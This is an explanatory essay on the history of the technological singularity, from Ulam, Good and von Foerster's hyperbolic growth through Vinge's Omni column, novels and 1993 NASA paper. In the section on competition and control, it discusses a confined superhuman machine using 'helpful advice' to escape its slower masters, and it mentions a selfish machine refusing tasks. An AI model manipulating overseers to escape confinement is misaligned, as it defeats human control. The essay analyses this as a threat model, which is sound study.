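# The technological singularity from Vernor Vinge to Ray Kurzweil, and its religious and transhumanist themes

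## The word before 1983 and the ideas it rests on

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when technology, usually by producing minds greater than human ones, changes life so much that past experience is no longer a guide. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word this use in 1983. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005, using it more loosely for a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. People who expect the singularity often expect other changes too, including an end to ageing and death. Critics have long compared the expectation to a religion.

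Most of the ideas behind the technological singularity predate 1983. "Singularity" was already a technical term in mathematics and physics, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his colleague John von Neumann had applied it to human history, and the statistician I. J. Good had argued that intelligent machines would build more intelligent ones.

### Singularities in mathematics and in black holes

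In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is not well behaved, often because it has no value there. The simplest example is 1/x. At x = 0.1 it equals 10, and at x = 0.000001 it equals 1,000,000. At x = 0 it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, also has singularities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in spacetime itself, and the most widely accepted definition is based on paths. Roughly, a spacetime is singular if a traveller could follow a path in it that ends after a finite time and cannot be extended. Many physicists take such a singularity as a sign that the theory fails there and that a better one is needed.

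The event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and is distinct from the singularity inside it. Nothing that crosses the horizon, including light, can get back out. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon has a radius of about three kilometres. Someone watching from a safe distance while a friend fell in would see her slow down, fade and seem to freeze just above the horizon, and would never receive a signal from beyond it. The friend would notice nothing odd as she crossed, and no local measurement could tell her where the horizon was. Once inside, she could not avoid the singularity, because it would lie ahead of her in time.

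Later writers confuse matters by mixing these two images. In the singularity image, a theory or trend line gives no answer past a certain date, and the sensible response is to look for a better theory. In the horizon image, the future may be orderly, but people on this side of the horizon cannot see it. The horizon is also an awkward image for a dramatic turning point in history, because a person who crosses it feels nothing.

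### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years follows the formula 2^(t/10), with t in years. It reaches 1,024 after a century and roughly 10^30 after a thousand years. Exponential growth can produce enormous numbers, but the value is finite at every date. The curve also has no special moment when growth takes off, because the apparent bend moves whenever someone redraws the graph on a different scale.

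Hyperbolic growth does have a special moment. Suppose x grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that dx/dt = x². Dividing by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t − T, where T is a constant that depends on the starting value, and so x = 1/(T − t). This is the 1/x of the last section, with x replaced by the time left until T. If x starts at 1 and t is measured in centuries, then T is 1, and x reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many happen before year 100, when the formula becomes infinite.

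In both cases, a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A^r. Growth is exponential if r = 1, and A reaches infinity at a finite date if r is even slightly above 1. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of growth at the rate A log A, which overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. The paper's author also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola may describe part of a process well, but something else takes over before the date at which the curve would reach infinity.

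Human population is the standard illustration. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) presents a hyperbolic model in which creatures that can communicate may become more productive as their numbers rise, so that a larger population grows faster. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that on the curve they fitted to 24 historical estimates, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The population would then become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the equation had an error of five and a half years either way.

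Doomsday did not arrive on the predicted day, although the formula had tracked the real numbers into the 1990s. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko analysed the data up to 2023 and found a hyperbolic stretch beginning around 1700, with a fitted singularity in 2030. A hyperbola can therefore fit nearly three centuries of population growth without predicting how that growth ends. Von Foerster seems to have known this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that the 1960 paper's own discussion expects social, biological or ecological limits to take effect before the singularity.

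### Von Neumann's conversation with Ulam

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped create game theory and the modern computer, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the memorial article for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1957) sent a draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that December and apologised that it was "written in haste".

Later writers quote a sentence from early in the published version, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). After describing von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about science, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam then turns directly to von Neumann's sense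 of humour.

This passage is weak evidence to build on. Ulam does not date the conversation. He puts von Neumann's previous remark in quotation marks but not this one, so we can't tell which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The passage also doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes it as a forerunner but admits that von Neumann still appears to have ordinary progress in mind.

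The adjective is curious because "essential singularity" has an exact meaning that both men knew. By the definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point*, 1/x has a pole at zero, a point where the function goes to infinity, rather than an essential singularity, where a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/x) rises to infinity as x approaches zero from the right and falls to zero as x approaches from the left. If x can also be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close x is to zero. Read technically, Ulam's phrase suggests a moment near which no trend holds, which is very different from a curve going vertical. But one hasty sentence is poor evidence that either man meant it technically, and "essential" may only be emphasis.

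### Good's intelligence explosion

Machines became part of the idea with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. He was using the word "explosion" by 1959. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

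The famous version of the argument appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

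He then adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the paragraph usually leave this condition out, and he is right that it changes the meaning a great deal. Good expects the machine to explain how to control it, rather than assuming people will know, and this helps only if the machine is already willing to explain.

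Good's claim that a machine "could design a better machine" is not enough to establish an "explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument with numbered premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He identifies its most crucial assumption as a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, a 10 per cent improvement might lead to only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would be better than the one before, as Good said, but the series would never rise more than about 21 per cent above where it started. The most intelligent systems might also not be the best designers. Chalmers thinks the argument survives if the thesis holds over a limited range that extends far beyond human ability, and that seems the fairest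 reading of Good too.

A successful intelligence explosion need not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, where a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. If each machine takes a year to design the next, ten years produce ten generations, and the tenth has finite intelligence however large the jumps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that a mathematical singularity requires design time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Chalmers treats this shrinking as a separate idea, a "speed explosion". If computers double in speed after every two years of work, and do that work themselves, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. He adds that physics would stop the process well short of infinity.

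Good himself claimed less. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explains that by "explosive" he means far faster than anything that has yet happened in a science. He also considers a ceiling on machine intelligence, which he thinks unlikely, and a selfish machine that declines to design its own replacement. He guessed 1978 for the date. By 1965 he said only that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but it did not happen by then either. The premise that machines can help design machines has held up better than the dates, since AI systems now do some of the research that goes into their successors.

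The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its summary ends with the prediction that man will probably "construct the deus ex machina in his own image", a joke that reverses Genesis by making humanity the creator of the god. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat later found among Good's papers, Good repeated the joke but suspected that "survival" in the opening claim should now be "extinction".

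### Transhumanism and the last things

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in a 1957 essay for the milder belief that humanity can transcend itself, while remaining human, by realising new possibilities of its own nature. In 1990 the philosopher Max More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. "Posthuman" describes a being, or an era, beyond the range of present human abilities. More kept humanism's respect for reason and its lack of interest in a supernatural afterlife.

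Eschatology is teaching about the last things, such as the end of the world, judgment and resurrection. Apocalypticism is the narrower belief that a corrupt present will soon give way to a perfected world. A church that teaches a last judgment at some unknown date has an eschatology. It becomes apocalyptic when its members think the date is close and read the news for signs of it.

### Three claims under one word

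Anyone who says that a singularity is coming may be making any of three claims: that intelligence will undergo runaway growth, which is Good's argument; that the future beyond some point is unpredictable; or that technological change keeps accelerating. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the field into three schools along these lines and complained about people who mash them into "Singularity paste".

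Accelerating change does not depend on either of the other two ideas. Population growth sped up from about 1700 without machine minds, and von Foerster could write an equation for it because the acceleration was regular. Such regularity makes prediction easier, at least while it lasts.

Unpredictability is even easier to produce. A nuclear war could make the next century impossible to foresee while technology went backwards. Good's selfish machine would also make the future unpredictable, because it would be far more intelligent than us and nobody could guess its plans. But it would never build a successor, so it would not set off an intelligence explosion.

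Runaway intelligence is the hardest idea to separate from the others because it seems to imply them. Yet it could occur without acceleration. If the design problems got harder quickly enough, each generation of machines could be far cleverer than the last and still take twice as long to design. Some prediction might also remain possible. A weaker player could not say which move Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would make, but could say with some confidence who would win. Similarly, people might know what a superhuman machine was trying to achieve, and that it would succeed, without being able to follow how. They might not know its aims, however, and Good's condition about docility shows that he did not take such knowledge for granted.

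Yudkowsky grants that the three claims support each other in moderate form. Faster technology makes clever machines more likely to arrive soon, and clever machines would make the future stranger. But the strong forms of the claims conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people, assumes that such machines will neither speed up the trend nor do anything unforeseeable.

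## Vinge's 1983 column in Omni and the novel that followed

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, came to the singularity through the difficulty of writing science fiction about minds cleverer than his own. His use of the word combines two of the claims that Yudkowsky later separated: that something more intelligent than people will soon exist, and that nobody can therefore see what comes after it.

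### The story nobody could write

"Bookworm, Run!", which appeared in the magazine Analog in March 1966, is about Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whose intelligence surgeons have raised to roughly human level. His brain has a wireless link to an enormous database. He accidentally gets into the United States government's main database and asks for everything in it, and one of the first things he learns is that this is a federal crime. He escapes, identifies the Soviet spies in town from scattered facts, and goes to them for help in reaching Canada. His pursuers catch him near the limit of the link's range, and it turns out that the Soviets have been enhancing a dog in the same way.

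Vinge thought the important sequel would be about the first human being with amplified intelligence. John W. Campbell, the editor of Analog, rejected the idea, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. The web essay *YouCannotWriteThatStory* interprets this to mean that nobody can describe superhuman thinking in terms a human reader would follow. It also says that plots run into trouble when one character is far more capable than the others.

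Norman doesn't pose this problem, because the surgery raises his intelligence only to the reader's level. He knows far more than the reader does, but he thinks much as the reader might with a very good library. A person whose intelligence rose by the same amount would think at a level the author had never experienced. Still, Campbell put it too strongly. Daniel Keyes had already published "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), told through the reports of a man who becomes a genius after surgery. This works because the man's genius stays within the human range.

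A critic at The Alexandrian reads "Bookworm, Run!" as a story about the first truly superhuman intellect and how incomprehensible it would be, and so finds Vinge's whole later theme in it. That description better fits the sequel, which Vinge never sold.

*True Names* (1981), the novella that made Vinge's reputation, is about hackers who meet in a shared virtual reality, one of whom seeks absolute power over the world. It appeared three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made such settings famous. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* praises the novella's cyberspace but finds the plot tangled in places. Vinge later cited the novella for a different idea, a machine with human abilities that would think very slowly because its hardware was too weak. Like Norman, such a mind is one a novelist can still imagine.

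### The panel and the column

Vinge told the magazine Locus in January 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In the passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he says it had occurred to him that if anyone ever built an intelligence equal to a human one, things would very soon be very different. The result would be "in some sense unknowable", because "the creative impetus would not be from us". He was recalling this nearly twenty years later, and the dictionary, whose editors ask readers for earlier examples, has none from before 1983.

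The earliest printed use of the term in these sources is a piece of about 900 words by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of Omni, a popular magazine that mixed science with science fiction. It ran as "First Word", the magazine's opinion column. Vinge calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. A blogger who writes as Socrates (2012) reproduces a scan of the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*.

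In the central passage, Vinge states that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. When they do, he writes, history will reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the knotted spacetime at the centre of a black hole, and the world will pass far beyond human understanding. He believes that this prospect "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", because it rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. He adds that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

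Vinge's comparison to a black hole is a little confused, because he names the singularity at the centre but wants the effect of the horizon. Ten years later he used a plainer image, writing that writers of hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge needs the nuclear war to hold technology back so that the characters stay human. This is the odder part of his argument, since a war would itself make the future harder to foresee. But however badly it went, the survivors would still be people, with motives a reader could recognise. Vinge worries about a future whose inhabitants we could not understand even if someone told us all about them, not one that is merely hard to predict.

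This was a serious problem for a genre that had relied on space travel. Writers had usually set their galactic empires thousands or millions of years in the future. If superhuman minds are only decades away, they will arrive long before those empires, which will therefore not be human. By 1993 Vinge had concluded that "sadly" even an empire confined to the solar system now belonged to posthumans.

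### *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge's next two novels depend on an invention called the bobble, a mirrored sphere that nothing can penetrate. In *The Peace War* (1984), people use bobbles before they understand them, mainly to control the planet. Time stands still inside a bobble, so anyone in one steps out years or ages later, no older than before, and cannot go back.

*Marooned in Realtime*, which Analog serialised from May to August 1986 before it came out as a book, uses the bobble to get round the wall. Sometime in the twenty-third century, everybody on Earth disappears except those inside bobbles at the time, who come out to an empty planet. When the main story begins, 50 million years have passed and about 300 people are left.

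Their equipment depends on when they left. The "low-techs" went into their bobbles earlier and have roughly the technology of the late twenty-first century. The "high-techs" left closer to the disappearance. They have spaceships, machines that respond to thought, private arsenals bigger than those of twentieth-century countries, and medicine that lets them live indefinitely unless something kills them. Even among the high-techs, a small difference in departure date makes a large difference in power. The reader can see progress speeding up by comparing the survivors, the last of whom left just before people would have become impossible to understand.

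Two of the high-techs, Yelén and Marta Korolev, have spent those 50 million years collecting survivors. They hope to restart civilisation and eventually to have a singularity of their own. Then someone tampers with their computers, so that when the settlement jumps forward in time, Marta is left outside and the jump lasts far longer than planned. She dies alone on the deserted Earth. Yelén asks Wil Brierson, a low-tech policeman, to find out who did it.

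Brierson questions his seven high-tech suspects and hears what each thinks became of the human race. One view is that humanity moved on to a higher form of existence, and another is that aliens wiped it out. The best-travelled witness, Della Lu, has spent most of 9,000 years alone exploring the galaxy. She has found traces of two other civilisations that disappeared in a similar way, but no proof of the cause. Her evidence doesn't settle the argument, since their planets would be empty whether intelligent species generally transcend or something generally kills them.

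Brierson solves the murder, but Vinge leaves the disappearance unsolved and never describes it. No character could describe it, because everyone who went through it is gone and the people left are those who missed it. Adding a witness would also have forced Vinge to write what Campbell had told him nobody could write.

Vinge gives the other reason in the book's afterword, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick quotes in *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001). Vinge had put a plague war at the turn of the millennium into his future history to slow progress, much as the Omni column recommended. Even so, his singularity arrives shortly after 2210. He apologised for showing machine intelligence advancing at what he suspected was "a snail's pace", and explained that he had needed civilisation to last long enough "to hang a plot on it". He told his readers that, without a general war, they would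 understand the Singularity "in the only possible way", by living through it. He meant this as a prediction, and the missing scene in the novel is consistent with it.

Reviewers disagreed about *Marooned in Realtime*. Kirkus Reviews (1986) called it "Easily Vinge's best work", while Publishers Weekly said it failed as a mystery because so few of the characters were more than stick figures. The novelist Jo Walton wrote in Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009) that the reason to reread it is the diary Marta keeps while she is alone.

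### How the word spread

Other writers were working on similar ideas. In June 1983, five months after the Omni column, Analog published Greg Bear's "Blood Music", which he expanded into a novel in 1985. The SF Encyclopedia describes it as a version of the singularity in which biology rather than computing quickly makes humans posthuman. Vinge later cited it as a depiction of the great changes happening within hours.

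The word took longer to catch on. After Vinge's column, the dictionary's next example is from 1989, when Marc Stiegler, a software developer who also wrote fiction, used it in two pieces for Analog. In January he published "Hypermedia and the Singularity", a science-fact article that, according to Author Wars' *Hypermedia and the Singularity*, was nominated for the magazine's own award. His story "The Gentle Seduction" followed in April. In it, one character asks another whether she has heard of Singularity and explains that it is a time when technology will change so fast that the effort of keeping up will overwhelm us. The printed text credits the idea to two people, "Vernor and Vinge".

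Stiegler's character doesn't mention greater minds in this explanation. Only six years after the column, the meaning of "singularity" had started to shift from superhuman intelligence towards accelerating change. Vinge resisted this shift, insisting in the Locus interview that the fundamental reason for a singularity is that technology creates something smarter than humans.

Stiegler also told the story of the transition from the inside, which Vinge had avoided. In *The Gentle Seduction*, as Leveau-Vallier (2016) summarises it, headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality enter the heroine's life one at a time. Each worries her until she tries it: "And then, it just didn't seem to matter". The story has no wall because no single step is too big to follow. Stiegler made this easier by choosing a heroine who lives rather apart from other people, so he hardly has to show what happens to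 a whole society when everyone changes at once.

The tone is much more cheerful than Vinge's. Stiegler reprinted both pieces in *The Gentle Seduction* (1990), a collection whose publisher's description presents technology as a gentle seducer that will make us "Masters of the Universe". Vinge's high-techs of 1986 and Stiegler's heroine of 1989 have escaped ageing, so singularity fiction was promising immortality several years before Vinge wrote his paper for NASA. By the spring of 1994 the singularity had enough enthusiasts for a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* to describe it as an illness, whose sufferers explain excitedly that it is pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics.

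### Novelists and forecasters

Vinge treats the difficulties of science-fiction writers as an early symptom of the singularity. This is plausible because few people spend as much time imagining in detail what technology might lead to, and if the careful ones keep getting stuck in the same place, the obstacle may be real. Vinge had also experienced the difficulty himself. He told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s he could easily come up with ideas that would not come true for 20 or 30 years. In 1993 he estimated that a new idea took about eighteen months to enter the general culture, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. For *A Deepness in the Sky*, the novel he was promoting in 1999, he retreated to a setting in which computers had not become conscious.

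But the writers were stuck because they already believed that superhuman minds were coming. An author who expected artificial intelligence to stall would have had no trouble writing about a galactic empire. Their difficulty is therefore good evidence that part of the field held this belief by 1983, but almost no evidence that the belief was true. If reality catches up with fiction faster than it used to, then technology or the spread of ideas has sped up, but that doesn't make the future unknowable.

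If superhuman minds are on the way, a novelist has to invent their conversation and reasoning, but a forecaster doesn't. Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science", published in Nature in 2000, has no characters. It describes a world in which genetically modified "metahumans" have taken science so far that ordinary scientists can only try to interpret their results. Chiang never has to show how a metahuman thinks, but he still makes a definite and quite plausible guess about what would happen to everyone else. The nuclear war in Vinge's column is the opposite case, because it would ruin most forecasts, yet novelists have had no trouble writing about the aftermath.

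Part of Campbell's objection still applies to forecasters. Nobody can work out in detail what a much better mind will invent, because anyone who could would have invented it already. That rules out a lot of what people would like to know about such a future. Forecasters already face this problem with ordinary research. Broderick asks how anyone can guess what a human physicist or engineer will come up with in ten years' time, let alone forty. Superhuman researchers would make the problem much worse.

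Vinge was inconsistent about how much he claimed. In Locus he used the phrase "in some sense unknowable", which is about as much as a novelist's difficulty can support. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, he said that what lies beyond the singularity is "completely unknowable". In 1998 he defended his views on prediction against critics who thought some broad features of that future might still be foreseeable.

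## Vinge's 1993 paper for NASA

NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held the VISION-21 symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge's paper for it, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the novelist's problem into a forecast with dates. In the abstract, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He then asks whether anyone could stop this, and what the best possible outcome would be like.

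### Four routes and a window

Vinge lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up" with more intelligence than people have. A large network, together with its human users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces might join a person to a computer so closely that the pair was superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the brain. He counts this variety as a reason for confidence, since the forecast fails only if every route does. But the first three routes depend on better computer hardware. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with his comments from 2003, Vinge (2013) adds that the fourth also depends on it indirectly, so a single obstacle could block all four.

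Vinge expected the event within thirty years because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years. To tie his prediction to fixed dates, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened "before 2005 or after 2030".

The date depends heavily on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing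 power doubles every two years, closing a gap of a factor of a thousand takes about 20 years, and a factor of ten billion about 66.

Vinge's window is close to Moravec's range, which runs from 2002 to 2032 when counted from the workshop. But Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, and thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. This should have moved his window later, but he did not change it.

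Vinge expects progress to speed up enormously once greater-than-human minds exist. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test every solution in the real world. People can run "what if's" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would run them faster still, and could use them to design better minds, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge calls this "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but he did not expect any quantity to become infinite. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea from about a dozen critics and sympathisers. In reply, Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, but worried that it sounded religious.

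### Competition and control

Vinge argues that nobody can prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it. A government that forbids an advance therefore only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thinks this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

Vinge's argument about competition works better against a ban by one country than against an agreement among all of them. Such an agreement would depend on whether rivals could check each other's compliance, which Vinge does not discuss. He also assumes that the winner of the race benefits, though he says the last step might destroy the people who take it. A government that believed this would have no reason to hurry, but it would struggle to know which step was the last, since every earlier one brings an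 advantage.

Vinge doubts that people could control superhuman machines if they failed to prevent them. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines with physical barriers or built-in rules and examining their results before using them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being under house arrest, with masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. He has little doubt that over a few years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also thinks that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

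The prisoner in this story wants to get out, as any person would, but a machine might not. Vinge also considers a machine that is a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities. He finds the idea wonderful, and imagines a universe that people never really understand but that is "filled with benevolent gods". He adds in brackets that he might wish to become one of them.

The bad outcomes include human extinction, but Vinge suspects that this may not be the scariest. Superhuman beings might still have uses for minds of about human ability, as people do for animals. Such minds might run devices or serve as parts of larger minds, and some might be so dedicated to their task that a person like that today would be put in a mental hospital. The only comfort he offers here is a "Meta-Golden Rule", which says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He remembered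 it from Good but could never find the source. Most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior party gains. A superhuman being might follow the rule if it expected to meet something greater than itself.

Vinge is more hopeful about influencing how the process starts, since small causes can have large effects and people could at least choose the initial conditions. He therefore recommends intelligence amplification, his term for raising human ability through networks and interfaces. He proposes chess tournaments for teams that combine people and computers, and brain implants for stroke patients, for whom a connection of even 100 bits per second would be useful. He thinks amplification is probably "a much easier road" than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind.

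Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also safer than building artificial intelligence, but he admits that he failed. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge adds that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a machine designed from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human.

In his 2003 comments, Vinge added that planning can help only if the change is slow enough. In a "soft takeoff" the transition takes decades or more, while in a "hard takeoff" it takes a few hundred hours. The hard takeoff he feared most was the end of an arms race, with two states handing over their judgment to machines in the last few hours. He hoped for a soft takeoff but expected a hard one. In a 2008 essay, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes,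 he imagined researchers trying variants of a theory until one works and transforms the world within hours.

### The dog that thinks faster

The prisoner with the slow masters is an example of what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs faster. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and he finds it hard to say precisely what that would be. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He clearly thinks it would not, though he allows that the result might be different if the dog's mind were also rewired.

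Vinge complains that most speculation about superintelligence imagines the weak kind, and the complaint applies to his own argument against confinement. The distinction also explains why he called the future unknowable. People could catch up with a weakly superhuman mind if they had enough time, because a person might have had each of its thoughts, but extra time would not help with a strongly superhuman mind. In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview with Wired, he made the same point by saying that Mark Twain, if brought to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish.

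The comparisons with a dog and a goldfish hold only if people would understand a superhuman intelligence as little as those animals understand people. Hanson objected in 1998 that a creature with a human level of understanding could follow higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. People can use language, writing and mathematics to work through an argument that is too long to hold in one head. A dog would lack these tools even if it thought faster.

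Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to see Hanson's view as more plausible. He described a being whose conscious part was hardly deeper than a person's but relied on extraordinarily good "intuition", produced by countless unconscious processes. It would be far more capable than people, yet people could probably understand what it wanted and decided. This considerably weakens the claim of unknowability he had made in the 1995 Wired interview.

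### Living for ever

In the last section of the paper, Vinge supposes that people get everything they could ask for. They become their own successors and remember where they came from. Those who prefer to stay as they are receive kind treatment, and perhaps even appear to be masters of "godlike slaves". Immortality would be achievable, he writes, "or at least a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive". For this he cites a 1979 article by the physicist Freeman Dyson and *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler.

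Vinge then argues that nobody could live for ever and remain the same person. If a mind's capacity never grew, within a few millennia it would be more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. To avoid this it has to keep growing, but when it has become great enough and looks back, he asks, what fellow-feeling can it have "with the soul that it was originally"?

The loop is not a threat in the literal sense. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so if it receives no outside input and always moves from a given state to the same next one, it must eventually repeat itself. But even 300 bits allow about 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Vinge is guessing how much variety a person can absorb, and his guess changed over time. In 1998 he could imagine living for ten thousand years. In 2012 he thought that a thousand years would do human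 nature a great deal of good, and began to have doubts somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000. He also leaves out forgetting. Someone who had forgotten an opera might enjoy it as much the second time, though whether a life of such repeats is worth extending is open to question.

Vinge's worry about growth is more serious. He developed it in *Singular Visionary*, his 1995 Wired interview with Kevin Kelly. When Kelly asked about his dream in life, Vinge said it was to be a whole lot smarter and live forever. He added that anyone who tried to define those two wishes precisely might end up with something "like what many people think Hell is". A creature a million or a billion times greater than he was would resemble him about as much as he resembled the fertilised egg he came from, and that was "beginning to sound like death again". Kelly objected that it sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but said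 it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly.

He then compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye. In a bathtub, the dye turns the water quite blue, and even in a swimming pool some blue is visible. Towards the end of time, the dye is going into the Atlantic Ocean, where all of it remains but no longer colours the water.

The comparison with the egg is weaker, because an egg has no memories or plans to lose. A five-year-old has both, but Vinge observed in 2012 that most people feel sympathy for the child they used to be and don't regard growing up as a death. If each century of growth were like that, there would be no moment at which the person died. But a long enough series of such steps still leads to a being that shares almost nothing with the person who began it. Vinge also conflates whether the later being is the same person with whether it would care about the earlier one.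 A mind might remember its human life perfectly and have little interest in it.

Faster communication also threatens the individual self. Strongly superhuman beings would probably communicate far faster than people can by speech or writing, and might copy and merge "pieces of ego" to suit the problem. If two minds can share thoughts as fast as either thinks, it becomes hard to say where one ends and the other begins. Vinge looked for precedents in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, a 1996 essay for a science-fiction convention, which he appended to his replies to Hanson's critics. Bacteria exchange genes across species, so the losers' solutions survive. When a business fails, its staff usually live on and take their knowledge elsewhere. He imagines minds that combine for an enormous problem and then break up into "smaller souls", some perhaps only as large as a human being. Competition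 among them would no longer be a matter of life and death, though none of these selves would be permanent.

Vinge concluded that the era after the singularity was too different to be good or evil in the usual sense, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. Yet he thought that much of what people value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. He ended by agreeing with Dyson, who described God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension".

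By this definition, strongly superhuman minds would be gods. God here is a stage that minds reach, with no role as creator or judge. The definition depends as much on the limits of human understanding as on the mind's own abilities. Vinge's paper therefore made godhood and immortality part of the idea of the singularity twelve years before Kurzweil's book. Unlike a preacher, Vinge offers eternal life and immediately explains why the person who receives it may not survive.

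Vinge thought carefully about the religious comparison. He told Kelly that there were plenty of apocalyptic visions but that his was "very narrow". He predicted only that machines as clever as people would soon lead to cleverer ones, and that this would end the human era. In 1998 he suspected that he had taken up the subject because he wanted rational argument about technology to satisfy "some kind of inner needs". When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable, Vinge felt like cheering, then noted that many of the most successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not they were true, though he added that sometimes they are.

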